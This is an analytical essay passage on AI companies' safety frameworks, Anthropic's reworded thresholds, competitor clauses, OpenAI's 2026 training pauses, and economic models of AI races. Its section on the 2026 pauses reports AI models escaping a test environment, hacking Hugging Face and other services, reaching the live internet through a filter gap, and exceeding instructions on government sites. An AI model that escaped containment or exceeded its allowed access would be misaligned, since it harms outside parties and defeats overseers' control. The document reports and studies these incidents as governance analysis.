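A team will start work on safeguards early if it knows that a threshold could stop a launch, but it can put the work off if it only has to describe the risk. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic would have faced public scrutiny, and perhaps regulators, if it had released a model in breach of its pause commitment. They doubt that the reaction would be the same if the company called the danger unacceptable in a risk report and still defended the release. Even so, they came to prefer an honest policy to commitments that the company would not keep, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

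Karnofsky's experience partly supports the objection. He believed that the old policy had made it harder to jailbreak Anthropic's models, meaning to trick them into giving forbidden help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized filters that block such help because the policy required them. Other departments had to build the filters into the products, keep them cheap to run and deal with customers the filters blocked by mistake. Many people in those departments had other priorities, and he doubted that they would have co-operated so well without something like the policy.

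He attributed most of this to a public goal that the leadership supported, and less to the threat of a halt. Preparation for the higher thresholds went worse, although the threatened penalty was far greater. Those goals were so remote that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

The consequences of missing a requirement seem to have motivated Anthropic's staff when they could meet it in time. When they could not, declaring that a model had reached the danger threshold meant a halt however hard they worked, and the only easy way to avoid one was to find that the model fell short of the threshold. This is one insider's account of one company, but it suggests that a framework should attach its heaviest penalties to requirements the company can realistically meet.

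Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls ambitious but achievable. These are "not hard commitments", and the company will grade its own progress in public. It has also promised to try not to weaken goals merely because it missed them. The main penalty for missing a goal is therefore embarrassment, which works only if outsiders or employees are paying attention.

### How Anthropic's threshold for AI research changed

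Companies can also avoid a costly finding by changing what counts as one. Anthropic has repeatedly reworded its threshold for automated AI research, the point at which AI systems do so much of the work to build their successors that progress could speed up sharply. The table uses the older wording quoted by Williams and Freund, along with Anthropic's current text and change log.

| Version | What counted as reaching the threshold | Stated reason for the wording |
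|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Two levels: a model that fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and one that dramatically accelerates the rate of effective scaling | The split dates from version 2.1, to clarify which abilities call for stronger safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | One level: a model that compresses two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Part of a complete rewrite of the policy |
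| 3.1, April 2026 | A revised version of the 3.0 test | To reflect the "underlying intent" better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or a doubling of the pace of progress that plausibly comes from automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration | To settle whether steady or slowing progress could count, if it would have been far slower without AI |

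Version 3.0 loosened the policy the most, by removing the lower level. A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job will probably arrive well before one that doubles the pace of progress, so the old policy would have required action sooner. Under that policy, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks of such a model to an acceptable level. It now recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" for safety, only at the higher threshold, and does not commit to making one itself if other developers do not. Version 3.0 words that higher threshold as Anthropic had already worded the upper level.

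The July 2026 change is narrower. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so effective scale grows ninefold. Twice that pace would mean two years of progress in one, or 81-fold growth. If a shortage of chips would have cut growth to threefold but AI systems doing research kept it at ninefold, AI would be making a very large difference, yet the company would not have reached the threshold under the new wording. Anthropic reasons that the trend may continue without accelerating if other factors keep slowing progress, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI ever faster.

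That reasoning is coherent, but if the chip shortage ended, progress could jump at a company that already relied on AI for most of its research, and the threshold would have given no earlier warning. Anthropic addresses one danger of such reliance separately, through a threshold for AI systems in a position to sabotage important work. The new test also leaves much to judgement, because someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. It is cautious in one respect, since automation needs only to be a plausible cause of the acceleration, not a proven one.

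Fear of a compulsory pause cannot explain the changes in April and July, because Anthropic had already dropped its pause commitment in February. But crossing the threshold still obliges Anthropic to get an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions, and it brings into force some commitments that depend on rivals. Anthropic describes the April changes as mostly clarification and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both claims are believable, but three rewordings in under five months, while models were improving quickly, make it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic was improving the definition or making it more convenient. Anthropic could help by applying the old and new wordings to the same model and publishing both results.

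### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which were stricter than those on any of its earlier models. They included filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and tighter controls to stop anyone from copying the model's weights out of the company's systems. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make such weapons. But it could not rule this out as clearly as it had for previous models, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution, which corresponds to a low cut-off in the decision rule.

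Anthropic could also make the declaration without delaying the model, because the safeguards were ready. The model went on sale the same day. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the weapons threat came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft by an employee. That argument is reasonable for novices, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it, and so made declaring less burdensome.

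### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident and a test result. In July 2026, its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services that OpenAI did not name (Fortune (2026)). On August 7, OpenAI judged that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gave both as reasons for the pause. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

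OpenAI admitted that these measures caused "great cost and delays" in its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It had acted before the evidence about Astra was firm. The company formally rated the model Critical on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, making it the first model to receive that rating. By then OpenAI believed that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber risk.

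A containment failure, not a capability rating, led to the second pause. On September 20 an AI agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company's safety case, its structured argument that the training was safe, was based on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, and later halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed and tested the system.

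The wider halt became public on September 25. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, but the company stopped only one training run at first, so the full halt lasted less than a week.

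While that pause was still in force, OpenAI also held back a model, postponing the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 because of its researchers' concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The company's annual developer conference, where it would normally want to show a new model, began the next day.

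### What the cases reveal about pressure

Companies sometimes act on expensive findings despite commercial pressure. OpenAI, for example, paused twice in three months while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

By then, however, staying silent also carried a financial risk. OpenAI's models had hacked other organisations, and Condon describes pressure from lawmakers and technical experts to slow down. Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. Another serious incident before the share sale could have cost OpenAI more than a short pause did. OpenAI's own potential losses from missing a danger had therefore risen along with the cost of delay, so a company that cared only about money might have made the same choice.

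Incidents also leave less room for motivated reasoning than test scores do. Once a model has broken into another company's systems, *p* is close to 100% for at least some dangerous abilities, so it hardly matters whether the cut-off is 10% or 36%. Anthropic's behaviour that summer fits this. In mid-August it insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training in some environments after Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its test systems.

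OpenAI's provisional rating of Astra on August 7 is better evidence of how a company reads uncertain results, because OpenAI was responding to a possibility. But the Hugging Face breach a few weeks earlier had made that possibility hard to dismiss. No such incident prompted Anthropic's decision in May 2025, but that decision was also much less disruptive, since it delayed nothing that the public knows of.

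None of these findings led to more than some weeks of delay and spending on safeguards. Karnofsky was worried about a finding that could stop a company for years, and these cases don't show how Anthropic or OpenAI would judge the evidence for one. In every case, the company also declared the finding. If staff at either company have successfully argued that a dangerous result was safe, reporters would have had no pause or announcement to cover.

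## How rivals' behaviour enters companies' safety rules

A company can accept that its model is dangerous and still argue that withholding it would achieve little because a rival is about to release a similar one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built this argument into their safety frameworks through competitor clauses, which make a company's obligations depend on what its rivals do. Some clauses allow a company to weaken its safeguards when a rival is careless, and others require it to improve them when a rival does better.

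The clauses that allow weaker safeguards depend on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk one developer's model adds to the risk other developers' models already create. Absolute risk is the total risk from a model, regardless of what others have released. A company can report a high absolute risk and a marginal risk close to zero for the same model.

### How every company's share of a risk can be zero

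Suppose three companies can each build the same kind of model. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if one or more of them release it, and zero if none do. Each company expects the other two to release, so it correctly concludes that its own release adds no risk, and all three go ahead. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths, yet each company's marginal risk is zero.

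The result changes if a company is unsure what its rivals will do. If there is an 80% chance that at least one of them releases, there is a 20% chance that the company's own release creates the danger, and releasing adds 2 percentage points to the risk on average. A company that releases six months before anyone else also adds six months of danger, even if its rivals were certain to follow.

Marginal reasoning also suits some threats better than others. Someone who wants help with a pathogen needs only one model that will give it, so filters on one company's model do little good if people can freely download an equally capable model without them. But each company runs its own risk of losing control of the AI systems it trains. If three companies each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With two companies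 it would be 19%, so the third adds about 8 percentage points, close to the 10 it would add if it were the only one.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and does not protect it comparably. OpenAI must meet four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
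2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

In the example of the three companies, the condition about overall risk would not restrain anyone, because once one company has released its model, the other two can truthfully say that their own releases leave the risk at 10%. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is a stronger limit, but it still ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the weakest developer. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a rival released a comparable model with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI could go down to 4, and so could any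 other company with the same clause.

A rival's conduct can also affect an ordinary release decision at OpenAI. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and any public evidence of how those developers safeguard them. The four conditions don't apply to this judgement, but OpenAI promises to publish any context that was decisive in a release, so readers should find out if a rival's model was the deciding factor.

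Rivals have less influence on the capability rating itself. OpenAI rates a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's newer model cannot make OpenAI's look less dangerous by comparison. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons similarly uses a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines help companies judge how dangerous a model is separately from deciding what to do about it.

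OpenAI has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, which it wrote to comply with California and European Union law. This framework has no competitor clause. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce that risk. The framework also covers smaller harms, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI may therefore have less room to use its competitor clause than the older document suggests, although it still decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable.

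The competitor clause may also change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's models were by then approaching or reaching the Critical level. The existing clause also covers that level, so a rival's careless release could give OpenAI grounds to relax its strictest rule, which by default halts development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

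### Anthropic's exceptions from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy had a much narrower exception than OpenAI's, but Williams and Freund trace how it widened. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. In the second version, a footnote extended the exception to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic added that in that case it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

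| Policy | Situation | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, and would press the US government to regulate |
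| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards if it meets the four conditions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close rivals have strong safeguards | Must meet a higher standard for its most capable models, and delay them if necessary |

The 2024 footnote was looser than OpenAI's clause in that it would have let Anthropic act on a forecast that a rival would soon cross a threshold, while OpenAI has to confirm that a careless release has already occurred. Such forecasts are easy to get wrong, and a company that wants to go ahead has a reason to make them.

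Version 3.0, in February 2026, reversed the default. Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it could not put those measures in place. The footnote had always made this commitment conditional, but Anthropic still started from a high level of protection and needed a reason to lower it. Williams and Freund explain that under version 3.0 the company starts from a lower level and goes higher only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

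Some commitments still hold whatever rivals do. For models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as the ASL-3 safeguards it introduced in May 2025. It now lists stronger measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing the model's weights, as recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

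In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to the policy saying it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment in other circumstances. This answers the worry that the new text ruled out a voluntary pause, but it does not oblige the company to do anything.

### When Anthropic must still delay a model

An appendix to Anthropic's policy lists three situations in which rivals' conduct creates a duty for the company. Two can require a delay, but only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the company's threshold for automated AI research.

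If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it were four months ahead of its nearest rival, it could wait at most about four months, but making the model safe might take years.

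Anthropic may also have to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then match or exceed their overall level of protection before going ahead. This duty no longer applies if even one competitor falls short. Suppose there are four such competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of meeting this standard. The chance that all four meet it is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them.

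The remaining situation covers individual safeguards and applies to all of Anthropic's models. If there is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay a model to do so. Anthropic's cost is compared with the competitor's, so even an expensive safeguard can qualify. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, takes a lot of computing power. If it proved significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could run it at about the same cost, Anthropic could not reject it merely for being expensive.

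None of this requires Anthropic to delay if several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the situations applies, and will then have to use its best judgement. It has no duty to delay unless it can show that it leads or that its rivals are careful, whereas OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can show that a rival has been careless. A false belief that rivals are careless and close behind would therefore save Anthropic money, much as Karnofsky thought a finding of no danger did under the old policy.

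If Anthropic goes ahead on marginal grounds, it has to explain itself. It promises to acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. When the absolute risk across the industry is high and a marginal argument is part of its justification, it must also describe:

- how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', and how this affected the assessment
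- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee Anthropic, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. This makes it harder for the company to use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse. But Anthropic decides whether the argument played a major role, and readers have only Anthropic's account of the comparison with competitors.

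### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to make its models safe and the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if that developer had not paused. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

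Anthropic (2026) also explained what had gone wrong with the old policy when it announced the new one. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it clear evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade governments and other developers to act too. But the evidence was ambiguous, and politics in the United States shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards that Anthropic expected to need at higher levels were also beyond any single company. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining the higher safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

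If Anthropic alone paused, the world would be safer only if the risk its own frontier models add (*m*) is greater than the risk it removes by staying at the frontier, through its research and its influence on other companies and governments (*s*). If *m* is 1 percentage point, a pause raises the total risk by 1 point when *s* is 2 points, but lowers it by half a point when *s* is half a point. Nobody can measure either quantity, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a low estimate of *m* and a high estimate of *s*.

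The length of the pause also matters. A company that stops for two weeks can keep its staff, its customers and most of its influence, so *s* barely falls. Anthropic's case is much stronger against a pause of several years, which it feared the old policy might require. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 show that a leading company can briefly stop some of its work on its own, but they provide little evidence about a long pause.

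### Objections to the argument

Every developer can argue that it is the responsible one and that the frontier would be worse without it. Each could sincerely believe this, but they cannot all be more careful than the others. The argument is correct only for a company whose absence would leave less careful developers in front, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell which company that is.

The argument also treats rivals' decisions as fixed. Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose, but a company's conduct can change what its rivals do. Williams and Freund suggest that a pause by Anthropic would have credibly signalled that it took the danger seriously, and could have prompted others to tackle the collective action problem. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a training pause soon after OpenAI's. This is consistent with one company's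 pause influencing another but does not prove it, since Anthropic attributed its pause to Claude's behaviour, not OpenAI's example.

Rivals' conduct is hard to verify. A developer can try out a competitor's public model and read its system card, but it cannot see how well the competitor protects its weights or what its unreleased models can do. OpenAI relies on public evidence when it considers other developers' safeguards, so a rival that protects its models well but publishes little could look careless. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts rigorously would be difficult to keep without the rival's help, and a rival has little reason to help a competitor that wants to justify weaker safeguards.

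Other companies may also copy Anthropic's retreat, as they have copied its policies before. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first. OpenAI notes that the reports it requires on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that it drew partly on Meta's framework when choosing which dangers to track. OpenAI added its competitor clause six months after Anthropic broadened its exception, but does not say that it took the idea from Anthropic. Williams and Freund worry that companies will use the 2026 change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding the risk reports and public goals that Anthropic introduced with it.

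### Williams and Freund's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund published their assessment with GovAI in March 2026, before Anthropic added its sentence about considering a pause. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because dropping the commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the policy closely.

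Those who favour Anthropic's decision to openly drop its pause commitment and add other measures argue mainly that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind, or used the footnote to proceed anyway, which would have rewarded it for understating how much its own models added to the risk. The comparison is fair, but the new policy does not remove that incentive. Anthropic can still justify a release by saying that its model adds little to the risk, although it must now do so publicly and with the board's approval.

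They also credit Anthropic for leaving its existing protections in place and for covering models that only its own staff use. They value the promise to match a competitor's better safeguard because it encourages a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, and they would like other companies to make the same promise.

Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for not correcting the many people who had understood its pause commitment as binding. Those people may now doubt its new promises as well. Williams and Freund also think that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, as Anthropic argues, the company should be pressing harder for it. They acknowledge that the political climate makes this difficult.

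They also think Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on anyone else. It could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required board approval to release any model above a certain capability level. Such promises would be a small burden compared with a pause, and no competitor's behaviour would give Anthropic a reason to break them. In their view, whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

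### Attempts to agree on common rules

If all frontier developers had to meet the same standard, none could justify a release by pointing to a careless rival. Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. Until governments set this up, it suggests that independent auditors or standards bodies could make these decisions on a voluntary basis.

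The companies moved towards coordinating on safety in the autumn of 2026. In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, although agreement could be hard to reach (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A few days later he called for common standards on misalignment, monitoring and security. *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* (李) cites a report by The Information that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body. Altman argued that the leading companies should start without waiting for legislation, but that worldwide coordination would need governments.

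OpenAI went further on November 30, in a proposal for shared safety standards. As capabilities grow, developers would have to show at each agreed threshold that they had adequate safeguards before going on. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's reasoning, which is close to Anthropic's. A lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI does not want to end the rivalry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, credit competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

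The proposal would make it easier for a company to delay a model, because it would know that its rivals faced the same requirement. But the companies would also need a way to verify that everyone complied, or each could again suspect the others of cheating and use that suspicion to justify going ahead. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. It has not yet specified the threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass.

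## What models and experiments show about safety in a race

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that a developer that slows down alone will lose ground to less careful rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled a version of this argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), before either company existed. They asked how many precautions a team would take if it wanted to build the first very powerful AI and precautions slowed it down.

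### How the race model works

Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI is deployed.

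A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2, team B has 0.9, and both know this. If enmity is 1, B gets nothing from A's success, so it will accept almost any risk to win. By dropping nearly all its precautions, B could reach a score of almost 0.9. A therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead (1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9). A wins, as it would have if neither team had cut its precautions, but the chance of disaster is now 70%.

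If enmity is 0.5, A can keep its safety at 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.6. To match that score, B would have to cut its safety to 0.3, for a 30% chance of a success worth 1. Letting A win gives B a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is just as good, so B has no reason to compete harder. The chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, when teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to 1.

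To compare whole races, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. A low *μ* means that teams differ little in capability, so cutting precautions can easily decide the race. With *μ* at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

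| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. If *μ* is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

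Lower enmity always reduces the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model with a pledge to share windfall profits. A company that would receive part of a rival's winnings has less reason to take risks to beat that rival.

More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. A team that can see a rival close behind knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. But when enmity is low, knowing every team's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own, as the last row of the table shows.

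### Later models of luck, money and trust

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, so a small lead is very valuable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states, using a number *m* to set how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 65% of the time if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. In the paper's main example, open information about capabilities is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. With open information, states that discover a wide gap compete less, but states that discover they are close cut their precautions sharply. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads are decisive.

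Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's precautions matter too, as they would if every AI company ran its own risk of losing control of a model. Each side is then less careful, because its precautions slow it down just as much but part of the danger now depends on its rival. If winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, enmity is at its maximum and neither side knows its own capability, each may choose only half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered.

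Besides learning how capable a rival is, firms can learn whether it has stopped development. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms advancing a technology that could destroy both their businesses. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the risk eventually outweighs the gain from going further, neither goes beyond a certain point. Both may race until disaster strikes if they learn too slowly that the other has stopped, or if they have too little trust that the other is rational enough to stop. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm may then wait for proof that its rival has stopped before it stops itself.

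In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. A firm that gets ahead of the safety research exposes both firms to disaster. The two main strategies are to race or to keep to the pace of safety research. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, both strategies are stable at intermediate levels, and only restraint is stable when the danger is high. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that abandons restraint can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

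Resource constraints can make a race either safer or more dangerous, according to a model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In the model, firms divide limited resources between safety and speed as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. The more firms there are, the larger the share each devotes to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe if there are fewer firms than the critical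 number, because they spend more on safety as well, but raises the risk if there are more.

On this account, whether more money makes a developer more careful depends on how many rivals it has. But this result follows from assumptions about what firms want and how they compete, and none of these models is evidence of how people at a real company behave.

### An experiment with 340 players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

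In each round, the players also got 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had made the most progress won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. For example, a winner in the 60% treatment who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of a setback. The loser ran no risk. Players could see the accumulated risk and both sides' choices and progress.

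The table gives a player's average earnings in points if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At the two higher risk levels, the better of these replies is to match the rival's choice. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players can therefore get stuck on Unsafe and average 6.8 points each, when they could both have had 59. Players could also mix their choices, and choosing Unsafe a few times was an effective strategy. In a nine-round game, a single Unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe, with at most a 10% chance of a setback.

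From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% treatment and 56% in both the 60% and 90% treatments. The planned comparison, between 60% and 90%, therefore showed practically no effect of risk (0.03 standard deviations). The gap between the 10% treatment and the other two was about a third of a standard deviation. However, Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. The gap was not statistically significant once they controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

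Participants with a greater general appetite for risk were also no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race. The experiment measured this appetite beforehand by having each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

In the main analysis, the rival's previous choice best predicted whether a participant would choose Unsafe. The odds were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Participants whose first choice was Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it again later.

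The evidence on race position is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When the participant had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Falling behind may therefore mainly affect players who have been careful so far.

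Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analyses of rivals' choices and race position, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. In their pre-registered analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, a rival's Unsafe choice raised a player's odds of also choosing Unsafe by only about a third, just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore be a difference between pairs.

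### Changed choices and changed beliefs

A race could make a company accept more risk, or it could lower the company's estimate of the risk. The race models cover only the first possibility. In Armstrong's model, teams know exactly how likely a disaster is and cut their precautions anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also know the danger at each level of technology. A firm that underestimated the danger might race when it would have held back with an accurate estimate, but in neither model does racing cause such errors.

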